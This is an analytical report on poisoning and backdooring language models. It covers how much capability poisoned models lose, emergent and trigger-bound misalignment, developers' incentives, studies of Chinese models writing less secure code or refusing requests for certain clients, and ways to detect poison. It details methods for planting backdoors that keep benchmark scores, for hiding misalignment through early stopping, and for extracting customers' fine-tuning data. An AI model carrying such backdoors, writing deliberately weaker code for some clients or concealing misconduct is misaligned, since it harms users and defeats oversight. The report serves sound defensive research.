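The argument is weaker for poison without a trigger. For example, a false claim about a well-known company affects answers to ordinary questions, and genuine text about the company counteracts the claim. The argument also applies only when poison is a small share of the data, since Halder and colleagues found that larger shares damage the model more generally.

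A contractor who adds a few poisoned examples to a developer's large fine-tuning dataset should do little extra damage to the model's other abilities, because the developer was going to fine-tune the model anyway. Someone who fine-tunes a released model to poison it and then republishes it adds a whole training run, which could do more damage.

This explanation still has to be checked against measurements of poisoned models. It predicts that adding a few hundred poisoned documents to pretraining will change ordinary benchmark scores no more than changing the random seed does. A consistent drop of several points from 250 documents would be strong evidence against it. It also predicts that a model that an attacker fine-tunes and republishes will lose more quality if the attacker uses narrow data, a high learning rate or many passes, and less if the attacker mixes in general text.

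## How much ability do poisoned models lose in experiments?

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data and then tested the models on ordinary tasks found no loss larger than the noise. Researchers who poisoned fine-tuning data found anything from no loss to a drop of 30 points. Most of that variation seems to come from how they fine-tuned the model and which model they compared it with.

### Poisoned pretraining data

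Souly and colleagues tested one version of Pythia with the German backdoor. Shortly before the end of pretraining, they trained the model on five batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, about 5,100 in total, and then on the last 995 batches of clean text. They then ran eight benchmarks covering science, logic, common sense and word prediction. The backdoored model scored higher than the clean one on four, lower on three and the same on one, and the average change was less than a tenth of a point.

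The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the score fell from 23% to 22%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Neither model did better than that, and the test could hardly have shown a loss. The researchers' score for the clean model on LogiQA also differed from the published one by 1.5 points, more than the poison changed the score on any test.

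This test was gentle in that the learning rate was at its lowest when the model trained on the poisoned data, so each poisoned batch changed the weights only slightly.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison, about 500,000 documents, and spread it throughout pretraining. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. The difference was also under one point for the two smaller sizes. If 500,000 poisoned documents do not lower these scores, 250 are unlikely to lower them.

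The poisoned models also did about as well as the unpoisoned one when used as agents. On 300 requests without a trigger, the largest poisoned models began their answer with the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. They matched the whole reference command on 11.5% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent. With so few requests, the first difference could easily be chance, and the second amounts to about one request.

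The comparison has two weaknesses. The poisoned scores are averages over several training runs, but the unpoisoned scores come from a single run at each size, so nobody knows how much they would vary from run to run. The tests were also fairly easy, because models this small cannot do much harder ones. On WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, the models scored close to chance. The tests would not have detected a subtle loss in a skill that only large models have, such as finding a bug in a big program.

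### Clean and poisoned fine-tuning of the same model

Souly and colleagues also ran benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned model answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. The researchers compared this model with Meta's original and with one they had fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Each figure in the table comes from 100 questions.

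| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound dangerous), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Both fine-tuned models scored lower than the original on all three tests of ability. The model fine-tuned without poison lost 45, 43 and 18 points, compared with 20, 30 and 7 for the poisoned model. So ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cause the loss, and nothing suggests that the malicious examples added to it.

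The researchers think the poisoned model may have kept more ability because its training data was more varied. If they paired each poisoned example with a refusal, as usual, the poisoned dataset contained harmful answers, refusals and harmless instructions, while the clean dataset contained only harmless instructions.

Some of the drop comes from the answer format rather than lost knowledge. The tests required models to answer with the letter of an option, which they had trouble doing after fine-tuning on only free-form answers. The researchers do not say how many points this accounts for. But a single pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 32 is only about 31 gradient steps, and it would be surprising if a model lost half of its school science knowledge in so few.

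Needless refusals also rose, from 6% before fine-tuning to 29% after clean fine-tuning and 39% after poisoned fine-tuning. The refusals in the poisoned dataset might explain the ten-point difference between the two fine-tuned models, but each model answered only 100 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the clean dataset contained no refusals, refusals in the training data cannot explain the rise from 6% to 29%.

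These results come from one poisoned model and one clean one. The 25-point gap on ARC-Easy is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but another pair of training runs might have produced a smaller gap or reversed it. The table is good evidence that fine-tuning without poison can do a lot of damage, but weak evidence that poison protects a model.

### Which model to compare with

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned Llama scores 20 points lower than the original, a difference that reflects both the fine-tuning and the poison. It scores 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison, and this comparison isolates the effect of the poison.

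Souly and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not substantially affect general ability. They compare the poisoned model with the clean fine-tune, which isolates the effect of the poison. They describe the two models as performing similarly, which is generous given gaps of 11 to 25 points, but the poisoned model scores higher, so the gaps do not weaken their conclusion.

Someone deciding whether to use a stranger's altered copy of Llama needs to compare it with the original, which scores 20 points higher. It doesn't matter to them that fine-tuning on an equally poor dataset without poison would have done at least as much harm.

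A developer whose contractor has slipped in poisoned examples can compare the poisoned model with the original, but not with a clean version of the same run, because they do not know they need one. If scores fall, they will probably blame the fine-tuning rather than the poison, and this evidence suggests they would be right.

### Backdoored models that lost little

Souly and colleagues suspected that a better choice of harmless examples would have prevented the loss, and other experiments support them.

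*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes two backdoors in copies of the same Llama model, one for answering harmful requests and one for switching to French. The researchers mixed the poison for the first with 15,000 general instructions written by people, and the poison for the second with 40,000 general examples. In the main versions of the attack, the backdoors worked in 99% and 92% of triggered tests, respectively. The poisoned copies scored 65% or 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 68% for the original model. On ARC, they scored 82% or 83%, compared with 82% for the original.

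The models with the harmful backdoor did worse on a third test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. They scored 45% to 47%, compared with 55% for the original model and 55% to 58% for the models with the French backdoor. Training on harmful answers may have made the models less truthful even when the trigger is absent. But the two kinds of model also learned from different harmless examples, which could explain the drop instead. It is impossible to tell which was the cause without models fine-tuned on each set of harmless examples alone.

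In the same paper, Llama 2 models with five older backdoors scored within a point of the original on MMLU. This result is less impressive because the backdoors worked in only 10% to 37% of triggered tests. A sixth backdoored model, whose backdoor worked in 93%, scored 38% on MMLU against 46% for the original. The researchers had downloaded that model ready-made, so the gap may come from some other part of its training. A strong backdoor does not have to lower the MMLU score, since the researchers' own harmful backdoor worked in 96% of tests in Llama 2 with no loss.

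The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, to imitate the backdoored models' answers to ordinary questions, and it picked up the backdoor too. The paper also shows how an attacker could reduce a model's ability by training too aggressively. The table shows the results for the French backdoor at different learning rates in full fine-tuning.

| Learning rate | Attack success rate | MMLU |
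|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 28% | 61% |
| 0.00002 | 64% | 61% |
| 0.00005 | 76% | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 77% | 40% |

The first increase in learning rate made the backdoor much stronger without lowering the MMLU score, while the last increase barely strengthened the backdoor and lowered the score by 14 points. With LoRA, the highest learning rate gave a success rate of about 80% and an MMLU score of 59%, so an attacker could have had the strongest backdoor and kept nearly all of the model's ability. Training for four passes instead of one did not change the MMLU score. These results fit the expectation that a high learning rate damages a model, but not that extra passes do, at least for a short run on general data.

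Work from 2026 gives a similar picture for other models:

- *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used LoRA to give four open-weight models harmless or useful triggered behaviours, such as stating who made the model. Scores on three tests of language understanding barely changed.
- *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) planted backdoors that make chosen text invisible to a model. It names one exception to the general lack of damage, Gemma-4-31B, which lost about 3.5 points on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers had deliberately not adjusted their settings for that model.
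- *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) compared methods that plant a backdoor by editing weights directly, without poisoned data. One method cost Qwen3-4B 8.5 points on MMLU but cost Llama-3-8B nothing. Two other methods changed the same Qwen model's score by at most 0.3 points.

All three compare the backdoored model with the original, the comparison least favourable to the attacker. The larger losses depend on a particular pairing of method and model, and a republisher who ran the benchmarks before uploading would notice them and try again. People who publish attacks have the same incentive as an attacker to keep ability high, so their figures are a fair guide to the losses in a careful republisher's model but probably understate the losses in a careless one's.

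### Changes in conduct

A model can keep its test scores and still behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for, without warning them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice as examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training data showed such behaviour.

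Two control datasets made the result convincing. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Unlike in Souly and colleagues' table, the malice in the data mattered, since neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code itself was enough to cause broad misalignment.

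This matters to an attacker who wants a model to write insecure code for everyone. An ordinary coding benchmark checks whether programs work, so it can miss security holes. But the model's answers to unrelated questions might alarm its users within minutes.

How often this would happen is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, and compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and those two each had more than 200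 billion parameters.

Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which training on bad medical advice led a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, while insecure code had no such effect on it.

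The misalignment also tends to appear late in training. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet measurably misaligned elsewhere. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping to honest developers, but it would work just as well for an attacker who wants a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves normally.

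### Is it really misconduct?

*Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on two datasets with no malicious content produced misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, about as often as one earlier study found after training on insecure code. A rate of 5% therefore proves little without a harmless fine-tune for comparison. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. When they controlled for answer length, the quick recovery that others had seen after a little corrective training largely disappeared.

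The most careful measurements so far are in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and toxic language, on 3,202 test items. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers. They also tracked general capability, coherence and refusals to avoid mistaking lost ability for malicious behaviour.

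The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. This seems to contradict *Position*, but its harmless datasets were not matched to harmful ones in the same way, and some kinds of seemingly harmless data may do more harm than others. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score is not always enough to tell what has changed. They trained each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

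Conversely, *SoK* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on data containing no code made the programs they wrote less secure, though the programs worked as well as before or better. Hazardous text raised the number of security flaws by 34%, more than twice as much as benign text did. Testing only whether the code ran would have missed these added flaws in both cases.

### Misconduct behind a trigger

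Misconduct that might expose an attacker need not appear in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time, though none of the three was about cooking.

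The backdoored model's score on TruthfulQA matched the original model's. In the original study, models trained only on insecure code, which misbehave without any special wording, scored clearly lower, at 47.4%. The score also did not fall when the misconduct was confined to one subject.

Such a trigger can arise without anyone designing it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as would happen if bad examples got into a developer's post-training data. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was told to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25.0% with 90%. The model had learned to associate bad behaviour with a format that resembled the bad examples.

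A small number of examples can be enough to create a backdoor. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisit, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 short answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in one unusual format, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Otherwise it behaved normally.

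Further training on good data reduces this kind of misconduct but doesn't quite eliminate it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the code-like format, about ten times the rate without that format.

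## Why would a developer rarely hide a backdoor in a model it releases?

The claim is that a developer would rarely train a model to misbehave and hide this from users, or secretly replace a model users already rely on. It can't be about fine-tuning in general, because developers fine-tune nearly every assistant they release.

Political censorship that users run into every day is not a hidden backdoor. Neither is a weakness that a model picks up by accident, even if particular words trigger it, because nobody planted it.

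The argument that developers rarely hide backdoors has five premises:

1. Hidden training could lower a model's quality, which developers measure closely.
2. Many employees and outside testers examine the model.
3. Anyone can study published weights for as long as they like.
4. A developer that got caught would lose trust and customers.
5. A company that hosts its own model has simpler ways to influence users.

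These are mostly reasons why a company would choose not to hide a backdoor. They apply less well to a company under government orders, and some do not apply to an employee acting alone.

### Quality checks and testers

The risk of making the model worse is a weak reason for a developer not to add a backdoor. The developer can add poisoned examples to post-training it was going to do anyway, and in experiments, careful attacks usually caused little or no loss of general capability. It also has the original data and a full set of benchmarks, and can make repeated attempts. A drop in quality is therefore more likely to expose a careless outsider than the developer.

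A large staff makes a secret harder to keep only if many of them have to know it, and one person was enough in AISLE's experiment with the Linux kernel. Colleagues could still come across the poisoned examples. If a dataset of 100,000 examples contained 90 of them, someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one, though they might take it for an ordinary mistake. Training records may not expose the backdoor, since the training loss did not reveal it in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments.

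Outside testers don't know which trigger to look for, and they may run too few tests. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, notes that most companies testing a model before they buy it try each variation of a prompt only once. A single try can miss a behaviour that appears in only some answers.

### Published weights and the price of getting caught

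A developer that publishes its weights lets outsiders study the model much more closely. The American security company CrowdStrike ran its own copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which let it avoid any filters on DeepSeek's app and read the model's reasoning. It published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) ten months after the model's release. The researchers looked for political triggers, which they say were fairly easy to anticipate. A deliberately secret trigger would have been much harder to guess.

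Still, a developer cannot recall published weights. If today's detection methods miss a backdoor, someone could find it years later in the copies that thousands of people have kept.

Chinese developers would have a lot to lose if someone found a backdoor in their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a strategy in which wide adoption of open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, other people had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A proven backdoor in Qwen would cast doubt on all of them.

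Suspicion without proof seems to harm a developer much less than proof would. A year after CrowdStrike published its study, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and competitive with American ones. So a developer that expects people to suspect a backdoor but never prove it has less to fear than the argument implies.

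Fear for their reputation also does not always stop companies from doing things they would rather keep quiet. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of secretly collecting the answers of American models to train their own. Copying a competitor is very different from sabotaging a customer, but if the accusation is right, these companies risked their reputations because the commercial gain was large enough.

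### What a developer could gain

A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt, so it doesn't need a backdoor to read them. It can also change the model's hidden instructions, filter its answers or replace it for everybody overnight. These methods are simpler than a backdoor and easier to reverse, so the company has good reason not to use one. Users are just as exposed to these other secret changes, and they have no model file whose hash they could check.

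With open-weight models, however, the developer can't see the prompts or alter the copy once a customer has downloaded the weights, so a backdoor could give the developer influence over the model's behavior that it has no other way to get.

One thing a developer could gain from a backdoor is the private data that customers use for fine-tuning. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider. Before releasing a model, they trained it to repeat questions from its own training data when it received a special request. A customer then fine-tuned the model on private questions and answers and put the resulting model online. With only public access to the customer's model, the provider could recover many of the questions, which it had never seen.

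The researchers tested this on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions in a dataset of 5,000, word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when they already knew the questions' opening words. Customers' fine-tuning weakens many backdoors, but this attack relied on it, because the stolen questions came from the fine-tuning data.

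The attack also counts against the premise that a backdoor lowers a model's quality. On MMLU, the backdoored models scored within one point of models trained the same way without the backdoor. The researchers tried several defences, including longer fine-tuning by the customer, and found none that worked without making the model substantially less useful.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues planted these backdoors in Qwen and Llama models themselves, so their results are not evidence that Alibaba or Meta has done so. The attack also depends on the customer letting outsiders use the fine-tuned model, so a bank that kept its model on an internal network would be much harder to steal from. But the experiment shows that the developer of an open-weight model could have a commercial motive for a backdoor and a workable method.

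### Governments and insiders

A government might value one successful break-in more than all of a company's foreign sales, and it might be able to forbid the company's staff to talk about the backdoor. Both possibilities weaken the argument that a developer would rarely hide a backdoor because it could lose trust and customers.

Chinese law gives the authorities some leverage over AI developers. According to CrowdStrike, AI services must "adhere to core socialist values", and providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The House committees add that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders help to sustain leading developers. These facts make it easier to imagine the state forcing a developer to plant a backdoor, but they are not evidence that it has ordered one. The rules CrowdStrike describes concern what a model may say, not the sabotage of customers'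 software.

The Chinese government would also have something to lose if a backdoor were found. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and also for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government knows these aims can conflict and insists on both. The House committees describe releasing open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, which works only while foreigners are willing to use that technology.

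However, dependence would also make a backdoor more valuable. A government could keep one in reserve for a war, when sales would hardly matter. Until then, the backdoor would cause no incidents for anyone to investigate. This applies to any government that can secretly compel a developer, not just China's.

An insider acting alone does not bear the company's losses, so the company's incentives are a poor guide to what that person will do. The insider has more to fear from being noticed by a colleague, traced through records of file changes, or prosecuted. The main protection against insiders is therefore the company's internal security. Outsiders can rarely inspect that security, and Forethought suspects it is too weak to stop a secret swap of models.

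A company that discovered such an insider might also repair the model and tell nobody. Public reports would then undercount insider attacks even if companies caught every one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

The best-known suspicions concern Chinese models that write less secure code for certain clients. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and changed only a phrase in its instructions about who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 phrases, for a total of 30,250 requests. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code for every client.

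When no client was named, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet, a relative increase of about 43%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

The Tibetan example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model gave only 250 answers for each phrase, and among 121 phrases one or two gaps of this size could arise by chance. The repeated effect for politically sensitive groups is better evidence. Another language model classified the code as vulnerable or not, and in a check of 85 answers its classifications matched a human reviewer's 91% of the time. Its errors should not matter much unless they, too, depended on the client.

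In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and a page for administrators, but anybody could open the administrators' page without logging in. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the site had severe flaws. A request for a football fan club's website also produced some flaws, but they were much less serious.

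The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on approved political views may have led the model to associate these groups with bad things and so behave badly when they came up, but says it lacks the information to settle the matter. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a think tank's brief on the same study, goes well beyond CrowdStrike's conclusion by raising possible intent in its title.

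### Qwen3-Coder and American clients

In May 2026 Booz Allen ran a similar test on four Chinese models and one American one, comparing code written for no particular client with code written for a US government agency (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When the code was for the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

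Refusals make these figures harder to interpret. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses one client's requests more often than another's, the programs it does write are not a fair sample for comparing the two clients.

Fox News asked two outside researchers about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London doubted that real officials would write such prompts, and said Booz Allen had published too little for others to verify its causal claims. Lennart Heim, formerly of the research organisation RAND, found the study credible but thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice". He added that unnatural prompts may not be necessary, because a coding agent can learn who its client is from a licence notice at the top of a file. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News.

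A stricter test followed in October. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the company Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, changing only who the client was. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Testing software then attacked each running service, and Hirundo counted it as hackable if at least one attack worked.

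Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced hackable apps 70% of the time for a US defence contractor and 59% of the time for a Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, an article on a Japanese security site. The US contractor's apps were therefore 19% more likely to be hackable. When the client was a Hong Kong democracy group, Hirundo found a 28% higher chance that one user could read all the other users' secrets.

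Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. If all of them counted, the gap of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so it is probably real but could be very small or nearly twice as large. A tester would need about 290 apps for each client to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 11 points. A company that builds only one or two trial apps before choosing a model would not be able to detect it.

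The comparison between the contractors also cannot show whether the model writes worse code for Americans or better code for Chinese clients. A separate, smaller test compared the American contractor with neutral clients. When the instructions also asked for secure code, the contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral clients' apps. The test included only 70 apps for the contractor.

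Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that none of the three gaps remained. The company offers this kind of alteration as a product, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps and in reporting that it removed them. With 190 apps per client, the test could have missed a smaller remaining gap.

### Planted on purpose or learned by accident?

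Luria describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as early evidence of backdoors, but neither company made that claim. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It also says it saw no backdoors in the code the models wrote. Only the first statement bears on what the developers intended, because a backdoor in a model can make it write code with ordinary mistakes.

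The small differences between clients are evidence against a planted backdoor. Researchers who plant backdoors often get the model to misbehave more than 90% of the time when the trigger is present and almost never when it is absent. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases for the Tibetan client and in 19% when no client was named. Qwen3-Coder's apps were hackable more often than not even for a Chinese defence contractor, which a saboteur who wanted to harm only Americans would have tried to spare.

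The flaws would also be of limited use to the saboteur, who would do better with a flaw that nobody else could find or use. Hirundo's attacks came from a public benchmark, so other criminals and spies could use them to break into the same apps.

DeepSeek-R1's triggers would also be odd choices for a deliberate backdoor. Chinese intelligence might want access to software written for Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the model refuses almost half of the requests for code for Falun Gong, which would warn the target and produce no flawed software to break into. Refusals and flawed code for the same groups look more like results of political training than parts of a plan.

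Hirundo's alteration supports the same conclusion, since removing the political alignment also removed the gaps. This evidence is not decisive, because retraining can weaken a planted backdoor, especially retraining on text about the groups that serve as triggers.

Political training is an incomplete explanation, however. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests as the other Chinese models did, but its code was no less secure when the client was the US government. Associations in pretraining text could also be a cause, for example if samples of poor code mention certain kinds of organisation. Claude's improvement for the same client suggests that models can adjust their work to the client without anyone planning it. *SoK* found that fine-tuning on data containing no code could make a model's programs less secure, so an accidental effect of political training is at least plausible.

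Heim called it "pretty implausible" that the developers had done this on purpose, and the evidence supports him. It cannot rule out planting, though, because a saboteur might prefer a small gap that is easy to deny. To find the cause, a developer could test the versions it saved at each stage of training. A gap already present in the base model would point to the pretraining data, while one that appeared during political training would point to a side effect of that training. If the gap appeared only after the model was trained on insecure code for American clients, planting would be hard to deny.

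A side effect can still do harm, and it may get worse without anyone planning it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that Chinese models are becoming more closely aligned with the Communist Party with every release, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. An attacker who can take over an agent by giving it instructions has little need for a backdoor.

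### The House committees' report

The two House committees published their findings on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American products. In Finding 5, they conclude that the risks are growing as the models become more capable and that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

The general point has good support because CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all found differences that a buyer's usual tests would probably miss. But the finding, as worded, is about what can differ and what tests may miss, and contains no accusation that a developer planted anything. The chairmen used stronger language when they opened the investigation in April, saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and that Chinese AI companies were beholden to China (quoted in House Select Committee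 on China, 2026).

The committees drew on company documents, published research, and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex. The classified evidence could be stronger than the public evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

Some of the most alarming material in the chairmen's foreword is about what people can do with a capable model that anyone can download, which is a different danger from a hidden backdoor. The foreword describes break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and a Chinese model that can build complete cyberattacks. A model with no hidden behaviour could be just as dangerous in this way.

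The comparison with Huawei is also a warning about dependence. American networks bought Huawei's cheap telephone equipment and later had to remove it at great expense. That is a reason for Congress to act before there is proof, but it does not make a backdoor more likely.

Smalley (2026) asked the three American companies for comment for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and none responded immediately. The article contains no reply from the Chinese developers.

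### What the lack of a confirmed case can show

None of these investigations confirmed that a developer had deliberately hidden a backdoor. There appears to be no publicly known, confirmed case involving a major developer. Even Semgrep, which argues against trusting open weights, could not point to one in July 2026.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely investigators would have been to find a backdoor if there were one. Let p be the probability that a model has a backdoor, as estimated before anyone looks, and d the probability that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the new probability is:

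P(backdoor | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 10%. If a search that detects nine out of ten backdoors finds none, the probability falls to about 1%. If a search that detects one in five finds none, the probability falls only to about 8%.

The value of d depends on the backdoor. Millions of people use the popular models, so somebody would almost certainly have noticed if a common English word made one of them write gibberish. A backdoor that responds only to the names of one company's files might never activate outside that company. The lack of known cases is good evidence that crude backdoors are rare in widely used models, but weak evidence that narrow ones are.

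Even investigators who find a suspicious behaviour may not be able to confirm a backdoor, because they must also trace the behaviour to the weights and establish that somebody intended it. CrowdStrike and Hirundo found such behaviours and traced them to the weights in models they ran themselves, but to prove intent they would need the training examples, internal messages or a witness. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but not their full training data, so an outsider who finds a suspicious behaviour cannot look up which examples caused it. The developers of K2-Horizon also publish their data, which would make it much easier to prove a deliberate backdoor or check an innocent explanation.

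## How can anyone tell that a model has been poisoned?

A drop in benchmark scores seems an obvious warning sign, but it is evidence of poisoning only if it is more common among poisoned models than among harmless ones:

odds of poisoning after a drop = odds before × P(drop | poisoned) / P(drop | harmless)

If 30% of poisoned copies and 30% of harmless fine-tuned copies score clearly lower than the original, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so a drop in score doesn't change the odds that a copy is poisoned.

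A buyer who rejected every fine-tuned copy with a large drop in scores could turn away many harmless models, because fine-tuning on harmless data often lowers scores too.

Benchmarks also miss poisoned models, since a carefully made backdoor barely changes the scores. Hu and colleagues conclude that tests of ability on ordinary inputs do not reveal their backdoor. When a model is poisoned in pretraining, the developer usually has no scores from a clean version to compare with.

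A large drop in quality is still a good reason to avoid a stranger's copy of a model, because the copy is worse than the original whatever the cause. To find poison, people have to examine the training data, search for the trigger or look at what happens inside the model.

### Checking pretraining data

A developer can start with provenance, a record of where each document came from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately from the main text, and being stricter with pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments.

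Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so changes to WordPress alone could protect a large part of the web. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes pages on their own sites, and stricter rules for comments would also remove some useful discussions.

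The next check is filtering. Ordinary filters look for poor quality, whereas a filter aimed at poison has to recognise the poison itself. Its recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches:

poisoned documents left = documents planted × (1 − recall)

If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 remain. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. In their tests, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor and 100 were not. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to catch more than 99.6% of the 25,000.

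Even so, a filter with 99% recall makes the attacker plant 100 times as many documents. Such a filter is more useful against behaviours that are harder to teach. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents for their strongest agent backdoors, and the filter would leave about 5,000 of them. With 2,500 documents, their backdoor hardly ever worked.

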